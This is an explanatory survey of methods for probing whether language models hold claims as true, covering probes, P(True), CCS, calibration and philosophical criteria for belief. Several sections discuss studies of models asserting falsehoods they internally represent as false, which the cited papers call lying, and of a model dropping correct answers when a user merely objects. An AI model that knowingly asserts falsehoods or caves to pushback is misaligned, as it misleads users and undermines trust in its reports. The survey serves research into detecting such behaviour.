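# Belief Probing in Language Models: Does a Model Hold a Claim However It Is Worded?

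## What it means to ask whether a language model believes a claim

Belief probing methods use the numbers a language model computes internally to judge whether the model takes a claim to be true. Researchers turned to these methods because a model's output is an unreliable guide to what it takes to be true. A model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and it may change its answer when only the wording of a question changes. The model may have an internal state, steadier than its output, by which it treats a claim as true. "Belief" is a provisional word for that state, and researchers dispute whether models have such states.

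A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector based on the text before it, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations of about four thousand numbers each. Belief probing reads one or a few of these activations.

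### One claim, many sentences

"The city of Surat is located in India" is a sentence. What it says, that Surat is in India, is a claim, or in philosophers' language a proposition, and other sentences can make the same claim. The sentence comes from a collection of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings with which Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how firmly models hold to true statements. Some of its relatives are easy to write down:

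| Sentence | Relation to the original |
|---|---|
| The city of Surat is located in India. | original |
| Surat is a city in India. | paraphrase |
| Surat is an Indian city. | paraphrase |
| The city of Surat is not located in India. | negation |
| The city of Surat is probably located in India. | hedged version |

A model receives a claim as tokens, and different tokens produce different activations, so each measurement applies to only one sentence. But the question "does the model believe that Surat is in India?" is about all the sentences that make that claim. Similar wording is a poor guide to which sentences those are. The negation makes the opposite claim even though it contains all eight words of the original, while "Surat is an Indian city" makes the same claim with only three of them. The hedged version makes the original claim with less commitment, and it is harder to say what "probably"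 reveals about the model's own state.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model and read its answer. Dies and colleagues, for instance, asked whether each statement was true, false or neither, and took the option the model gave the highest probability. That choice alone doesn't show how close the decision was. A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a number or in words, but this is still an answer that the model has learned to write.

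Credence is a finer measure, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that Surat is in India has a credence of 0.1 that it isn't, so they think the claim is nine times as likely to be true as false. To get such a number from a model, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability of each option as the next token. Suppose the question is which country Surat is in, the proposed answer is "India", and the model gives 0.72 to (A) and 0.18 to (B), with the rest spread over other tokens. Counting only the two options, P(True) is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.8.

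P(True) is a prediction about text, though it resembles a credence, and the prompt's format affects it. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities when it judged answers written by people. When it judged its own answers with no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 0.5, and adding examples improved it.

In the remaining method, the researcher feeds the model the sentence without asking a question, records one of the model's activations, and passes it to a probe, a small classifier trained on statements labelled true or false. The probe returns a score for the sentence. Since the model does not have to write anything, this method bypasses the last stage of computation, where the model selects its next word. The score also depends on the examples used to train the probe.

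### Two measures of a good score

Any of these scores can be compared with the facts, and researchers mostly do so with AUROC and calibration.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

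AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores are halved, it stays at 0.83, although a claim that scored 0.9 now scores 0.45. Calibration is sensitive to this change because it measures how closely confidence matches how often the claims are correct. If a model gives ten claims a confidence of 0.7 and seven are true, it is calibrated at that level; if only five are true, it is overconfident by 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all levels of confidence, where 0 is best. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts to which a model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. The model's stated probabilities had an overall calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its activations.

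### Why the methods disagree

One reason a model's statements can differ from its internal representations is that it learns from human writing, which includes common mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that makes a false claim, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney", represents the error internally. On questions about popular misconceptions, the paper's probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across eleven models, far better than P(True). The probes lost this advantage on ordinary questions. So the gap between what a model says and what it represents may be large where human writing favours a falsehood, and absent elsewhere.

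Such a gap looks like lying, where the model knows the truth but asserts a falsehood, only when the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found that these cases were common in only one of three sets of questions. In other mismatches, the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe was merely unsure. In still others, the probe and the answer were each better on different questions, so averaging the two often worked better than using either alone.

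Liu and colleagues also point out that the comparison is unfair, because a probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. For GPT-J, the probe scored 71.0% on a set of true and false assertions where direct answers scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing. But when the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets. Part of a probe's lead can therefore come from its training rather than from knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal.

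The methods are also affected by different things. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions, then had the user object and name a plausible wrong answer. Tran scored four signals before and after the objection using AUROC, which measures how well a signal ranks the model's correct answers above its incorrect ones. One of the signals was likelihood, the average probability the model gave to the words of its own answer.

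| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Three of the signals diverged after the objection, a single turn of conversation. Before it, they were equally good at ranking, and a researcher could have taken them for measures of the same underlying confidence. Tran concludes that signals that respond to different interventions cannot all be estimates of the same thing. The exact pattern was specific to Qwen2.5-7B, but the signals disagreed in the other models too.

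Stated confidence can be too low or too high. In Tran's experiment, it was about 0.3 below the model's accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found overconfidence instead. One model gave a confidence of 90 out of 100 for a wrong answer.

### Two other questions: truth and other people's beliefs

Whether a language model believes that Surat is in India is a separate question from whether Surat is in India, because a believer can be wrong. For this reason, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, preferred the word "belief" to "knowledge", which on the traditional definition also requires truth and justification.

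The difference between what a model believes and what is true complicates the use of AUROC. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 10 claims out of 100. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would disagree with the facts on those 10. A probe that got all 100 right would be detecting something other than the model's beliefs, perhaps information that the model carries but does not use. A high AUROC against the facts is encouraging, because capable models are right about most simple matters, but it does not by itself show that the probe detects belief.

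The other question is whether a model can represent what somebody else believes. "Mary believes that Surat is in Pakistan" can be true although Surat is in India, and a model may represent Mary's belief without sharing it. In one of the stories used by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor is not looking. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true for the reader, who knows about the swap, and false for Noor. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of probes on the reader's view and another on the character's, using the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads recovered the reader's view. On the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, though those on a group of heads in the middle layers passed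 80% accuracy. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that prompt changes that should not matter also shifted the model's representation of the character's view, while its representation of the reader's view held fairly steady.

Recent studies have begun to show how a model keeps a character's belief separate from reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". They copied small parts of the activations from one run into another and found that one part stores a colour without marking whose view it is, while another, active when the model processes the question, selects between Anna's view and reality. Some of these mechanisms may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026),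 in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that largely the same attention heads respond to a character's outdated belief, an outdated photograph, and a Python variable that keeps an old value.

Confusing whether a model believes a claim with whether it recognizes that a user does leads to wrong conclusions about either. James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, and according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models judged facts correctly about 91% of the time. Yet when a user said "I believe that…", they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge the belief if it was false, and often corrected the user instead. The models' own view of the claim seems to have affected their answers about the user's belief. This effect also depends on wording. In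 *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), the gap between true and false beliefs ranged from 50 points to minus 14, depending on the verb.

### What a stable belief would do

Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, argues that it is useful to talk about a system's beliefs only if its behaviour is coherent. If we could infer nothing about its response in one situation from its response in another, the word "belief" would describe nothing. For a single claim, coherence requires three things.

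A belief should not change when the claim is paraphrased. If a probe gives 0.9 to "The city of Surat is located in India", it should give about 0.9 to "Surat is an Indian city". Hase and colleagues tested models' answers for the same consistency, using pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates". They found that models of about 100 million parameters, which is very small by present standards, were consistent less than 70% of the time. However, a probe can easily be stable under paraphrase by accident, as a broken probe would be if it gave 0.8 to every sentence.

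A belief should also reverse under negation, which the broken probe's output cannot do. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in "The city of Surat is located in India", it should have a credence of 0.1 in "The city of Surat is not located in India". A model can meet this requirement without a firm opinion either way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for a model that has too little support to accept either a claim or its negation. If acceptance requires a credence of at least 0.8, a model with a credence of 0.5 in both accepts neither, and a probe that must label every sentence true or false will misreport the model's position.

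Finally, a belief should change in response to relevant evidence in the context and to nothing else. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether it could answer a question, using only questions without accompanying documents. Its estimate still rose, as it should, when they supplied a relevant document. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", in front of true statements about real cities. The invented places are irrelevant to where real cities are, yet in the median model about half of the true statements it had accepted were no longer judged true.

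Relevance is not always easy to judge. When the user in Tran's study said only "I think that's wrong", across 200 questions Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 correct answers and corrected 12 wrong ones. An objection from a well-informed person is some evidence of error, so it might reasonably lower the model's credence in its answer, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular replacement.

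## How a probe reads truth from a model's activations

Before training a truth probe, researchers choose which labelled statements to use and the layer and token at which to record the model's activations. Much of what the probe finds depends on these choices. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

### Statements, layer and token

The statements are usually short and plain. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and later studies reused them. About half of the sentences on each topic are true, according to the counts in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), so a probe can't score well just by favouring one label. Many collections use templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that true and false sentences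 have the same grammar.

Researchers usually try many layers. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on statements set aside for this choice. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead uses the ratio of the distance between the true and false groups to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaked about two fifths of the way through the layers. In the older Llama-2-7B, it peaked for only one topic, so some models have no obviously good layer.

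A probe usually reads the activation at the last token, because at an earlier token, such as "Surat" in "The city of Surat is located in India", the model has not yet processed a complete claim. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) copied activations between runs to find where the relevant information is located. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run on the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada". The model's answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the sentence, or the end of the prompt, just before the answer. They probed the activation at the full stop because it comes after the whole claim but before the answer.

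Researchers then train the probe on some of the statements and test it on others. Testing on a new topic is more demanding than testing on new sentences about an old one, because a probe that has only learned which country names tend to appear in true sentences will fail on animals. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. To avoid testing the probe on rewordings of its training questions, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, kept all wordings of a question on the same side of the split.

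### Two ways to find a direction

For an activation h, a logistic probe computes

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation h. The product w · h multiplies each weight by its matching number and adds up the results. Adding the constant b gives a score, w · h + b, which the function σ maps to a value p between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

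A difference-of-means probe gets its weights by subtraction:

w = μ(true) − μ(false),

where μ(true) is the average activation of the true statements and μ(false) that of the false ones. A simple place for the boundary is halfway between the two averages.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. In the invented example below, the first number rises by 4 and the second by 3 when a statement is true, and the first rises by 6 when the statement is about a city rather than a medicine.

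| Statement | Label | Activation | Difference-of-means score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Surat is located in India. | true | (10, 4) | 24.5 |
| The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | false | (6, 1) | −0.5 |
| Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia. | true | (4, 4) | 0.5 |
| Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina. | false | (0, 1) | −24.5 |

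The true average is (7, 4) and the false average is (3, 1), so their difference, w, is (4, 3), which is exactly what truth adds. At the halfway point, (5, 2.5), w · h equals 27.5, so the score for pentobarbital is 4 × 4 + 3 × 4 − 27.5, or 0.5. The probe classifies all four statements correctly, but two of them only narrowly, because the topic also affects the first number.

Logistic regression finds a different direction. If training runs long enough without other constraints, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the line where the second number equals 2.5. This boundary is safer for classification because no statement is close to it. But its direction, (0, 1), differs from the change in activation between false and true statements, which is (4, 3). Adding (4, 3) to the activation of the false statement about zolpidem gives (4, 4), the activation of a true statement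 about a medicine. Moving along (0, 1) can't produce that activation because it leaves the first number unchanged.

Marks and Tegmark argue for using the difference of means when the aim is to find how a model represents truth. Jang and colleagues chose it because the probes they tuned more closely to one answer format transferred worse to other formats.

### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network as their probe instead of looking for a direction. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a probability that the statement is true. On topics absent from its training, it labelled between 71% and 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the language model. This result showed that activations contain information about truth that carries over from one subject to another, though the probe did poorly on sentences containing "not".

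The method is still used in *LUMOS*, which joins a multiple-choice question to each answer in turn and selects the answer with the highest score. However, the method needs labels, and a flexible network can overfit to peculiarities of the training set.

### Training without labels

Claims can't be reliably labeled true or false when nobody knows the answers. A few months earlier, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true.

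The researcher writes each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each version. The two differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the difference in wording, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe of the logistic form to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

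consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the confidence term is 0.2², or 0.04. The total is 0.05. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would have a perfect total of 0 if not for the confidence term, which raises its total to 0.25 per question.

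The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so CCS separates claims into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. A prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

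Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could track whether a question contains an even number of letters. It would give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of each question that does, and the reverse for the rest. The two values would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so both terms of the loss would be 0 even though the probe's output is unrelated to truth.

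The property that training finds then depends on which properties are most prominent in the activations. The most prominent is whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", and subtracting the averages removes it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes the next most prominent property is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption with film reviews, which the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had to judge positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen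 at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive or negative.

In another experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text. Its worked examples only showed that she gives wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

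Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the film-review experiment may respond only to whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the word in the sentence about Alice, without any representation of her opinion. Either way, it is not detecting whether the review is positive.

Adding more logical conditions may not solve the problem, because Alice's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone's. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many people and groups believe. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all their experiments. Labels keep the probe from tracking Alice's beliefs wherever she is wrong, but they also limit it to questions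 that people can answer.

### A direction that changes the answer

Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements to test whether one direction separates true from false across very different subjects. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

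A probe might separate true from false statements by detecting likely text, since true sentences are often likelier than false ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements, especially those where likely statements are often false. For example, the likeliest country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

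They also tested whether the model uses the direction. In the prompt, a statement about a Spanish word came before the words "This statement is:", and the model had to continue with TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, with its length set to carry the average false statement to the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B the results were:

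| Training statements | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

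The probes were about equally accurate on these Spanish statements, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the large differences in effect. However, the last row shows that a direction learned from likelihood alone changed the model's answers considerably. The strong correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish statements may explain this. Success in a causal test therefore does not prove that a direction represents truth.

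Jang and colleagues recently ran a similar test on models' judgments of proposed answers. Moving the activations one unit along their difference-of-means direction multiplied the odds of a "Yes, correct" verdict against a "No" by about eleven. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect.

### More than two kinds of statement

A probe can find only the distinctions in its training labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The model's activations contained the information, but in different categories from those the researchers first tried.

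True and false may be the wrong categories for some statements, such as those about the invented city of Norminsk. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that two-class probes often label such statements true or false with high confidence. Their probe, sAwMIL, has a third class, "neither".

sAwMIL also drops the assumption that the evidence is at the last token. It treats a sentence as a bag of activations, of which perhaps only a few matter. A first classifier finds the tokens that best distinguish, say, true sentences from the rest. The method keeps the highest-scoring of these, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second classifier on individual tokens. Doing this once for each class produces three probes, and a final step turns their scores into three probabilities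 that add up to 1.

Across 16 models, this probe transferred to new topics better than the two-class probes did. Its directions for true and false were also far from opposite. Their effective rank was 1.93, whereas it would be close to 1 if they lay on one line and 2 if they were independent.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's causal test partly conflicts with Marks and Tegmark's. They shifted the activation just before the word that completes the claim and measured how much more the correct word's probability changed than a random word's. On their scale, sAwMIL's truth direction had an effect of 0.439, while the difference of means had an effect of 0.155, the smallest of the four probes tested. The two studies intervened at different tokens and measured different outputs, so the best direction may depend on how the model uses it next.

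Other results also suggest that a single direction is too simple. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single direction in small models with a linear probe that could use every dimension. The single direction fell further behind the probe as the share of facts the model could not produce increased. So a single direction may fit best where a model knows its subject.

"Neither" may be too broad a category. Dies and colleagues added fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which models have probably seen in training. In the models' activations, these were more clearly separated from factual statements than statements about invented places were. When they retrained the probe on the same model, changing only the labels so that the statements about invented places counted as true, it stopped accepting up to 32.7% of the genuinely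 true statements it had accepted before.

Early evidence suggests that false statements should also be divided into kinds. "Paris is in Spain" is false but could have been true, while a triangle with four sides is impossible. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model, a truth probe separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Its AUROC for impossible against merely false statements was 0.20, far enough below 0.5 to suggest that it ranked the impossible ones as less false. A second probe, trained to detect impossibility, separated impossible from merely false statements perfectly on new topics, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. Yet when asked, the model called 12 of 15 ordinary false statements contradictions.

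The perfect score comes from one model and 15 topics, so it could easily drop in a larger test. Impossibility also overlapped with nonsense in the activations. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a related study, which found that several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, distinguish at a basic level between commonplace, improbable and impossible events.

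### What the probe has learned by itself

A probe can reach high accuracy either because the activations represent the property or because the probe has learned the task from its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to distinguish these explanations, using parts of speech. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. A comparable control for truth would give all sentences about Peru one random label and all sentences about Kenya another.

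Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network's extra 0.1 points are weak evidence about the activations, since the network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes to networks like Azaria and Mitchell's, although the linear probe in this comparison also memorized a good deal.

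The test depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the control task unlike natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success is more common for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves this shortcut. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC is on average 0.284 higher than the control's.

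Even with a control for memorization, a probe may be detecting another property that the activations represent and that happens to accompany truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, could not rule out sentence length, because its harder statements were also longer. Checking for such a shortcut requires new test statements in which the suspected property does not accompany truth.

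### From a score to a credence

A linear probe's raw score measures how far an activation lies from the boundary, scaled by the length of w. Passing the score through σ gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number need not behave like a credence. In the worked example, pentobarbital's score of 0.5 becomes σ(0.5), or 0.62. Doubling every number in every activation only changes the units and leaves the model's belief about pentobarbital the same. But the weights double as well, so the score rises to 2, and σ(2) is 0.88.

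Logistic regression has a different problem when a boundary separates the training statements perfectly. Training can then always improve the fit by lengthening w, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. This makes the probe more confident but adds no information about where the boundary should be.

Calibration converts a probe's scores into probabilities, using labelled statements held out from training. Dies and colleagues reserved about 20% of their data for this. Suppose 40 of the reserved statements score between 0 and 1, and 30 of those are true. A new statement that scores in that range then gets a 0.75 probability of being true. Researchers often fit a smooth curve to the scores instead of sorting them into ranges.

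Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels for each statement. The researcher picks an error rate, say 10%, and uses the reserved statements to decide how unusual a score must be to exclude a label. The set then contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, as long as the new statements resemble the reserved ones. The set {true} is a confident reading, {true, false} is an uncertain one, and an empty set means the statement is unlike any of the classes.

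A probe's output can reasonably be compared with a credence only after calibration. Even then, a score of 0.75 means that three quarters of statements with similar scores are true, which may differ from how strongly the model holds them. The ambiguity is greatest in the middle of the scale, where a score of 0.5 could come from an undecided model or from one with a firm view that the probe cannot detect.

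## When a readable signal counts as a belief

Suppose a calibrated probe gives 0.95 to "Surat is an Indian city". To conclude that the model believes Surat is in India, a researcher has to argue in steps:

1. A probe can decode from the model's activations whether a claim is true.
2. The model represents what the probe decodes.
3. The model uses that representation to produce its output.
4. Therefore, the model believes the claims it represents as true.

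Some critics argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. Similarly, a model trained to predict text may track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether models do this as an open empirical question.

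A high AUROC is not enough to establish decoding. Researchers need undisputed labels, so they train probes on settled facts. The true claims in such a set are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so the probe could be tracking any of these properties instead of truth. The remedy is to test the probe on claims where these properties differ, but nobody has undisputed labels for claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where a model's opinion would be most interesting.

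Even if the probe decodes truth, the model may not represent it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't represent its age. The philosopher Harding, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, proposes that an activation pattern represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern could be wrong. For truth, Herrmann and Levinstein consider the last condition automatic, since a model that marks claims as true can always mark a false claim as true. Researchers who have decoded truth therefore still need to show that the model uses the pattern.

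A probe can perform well above chance on a signal that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict whether a model will give up its answer, then removed them. One direction's probe scored 0.632, which was statistically significant, but removing that direction changed nothing. Removing one that scored 0.710 also had no effect. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to set a threshold, but they show that statistical significance is a poor substitute for testing whether removing a direction changes the model's behavior.

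Showing that a model uses a signal doesn't show that the signal is a belief. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text changed a model's answers, but representing text as likely is not the same as believing it. An argument that a signal is a belief therefore needs to explain what makes the signal belief-like, beyond its effects.

### Can a probe capture truth at all?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can decode truth for every sentence, however capable the model. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate that picks out exactly its own true sentences. For example, a probe can't correctly classify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe returns FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it returns TRUE, the sentence is false, so the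 probe is wrong either way. A more complicated probe would have the same problem.

Jansma also tried a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B, which classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly. It handled "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without creating a paradox, but its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to let truth come in degrees. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it must also have the score 1 − x, so x is 0.5 and a probe that returned 0.5 would be right. But no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". Any score below 0.5 makes it completely true, so its score should be 1, and any other score makes it completely false, so its score should be 0. A theory can exclude sentences like this one, but then it can't describe its own scores exactly.

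The argument rules out a universal truth probe but not a belief probe, which reports only whether the model accepts a sentence. Suppose the sentence is "The belief probe returns FALSE on this sentence." If the model doesn't accept it, a correct probe returns FALSE, so the sentence is a truth the model doesn't believe. If the model accepts it, the probe returns TRUE, so the sentence is false and the model has a false belief. Neither result is paradoxical, since any believer can miss a truth or believe a falsehood.

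The argument also doesn't prevent a probe from being reliable on a restricted class of sentences. Statements about cities and medicines don't mention probes, so a probe could in principle be right about all of them. The paradox only rules out a probe that is right about every sentence in English.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

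The accuracy criterion requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on claims about which the model should have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but assumes nothing about their views on monetary policy. A probe that correctly classifies nearly all statements about capital cities meets the criterion. A model trained on carefully falsified text would probably fail it, even if its conclusions were reasonable given that text. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but decided against it for models trained on ordinary text because reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain success.

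Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other and to extend to logical combinations of claims. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading because they describe the same scene. If the readings are credences, they must also meet numerical constraints. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it should give the claim that joins them with "and" something between 0.7 and 0.8. The combined claim can't be likelier than its less likely half, and the chance that at least one half is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2. A probe also fails if it gives 0.9 to "Seven is larger than two" and 0.3 to "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", because the first claim implies the second and so can't be more likely.

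Like CCS, a test of coherence needs no labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, properties unrelated to truth can also pass the test, which is the weakness Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS.

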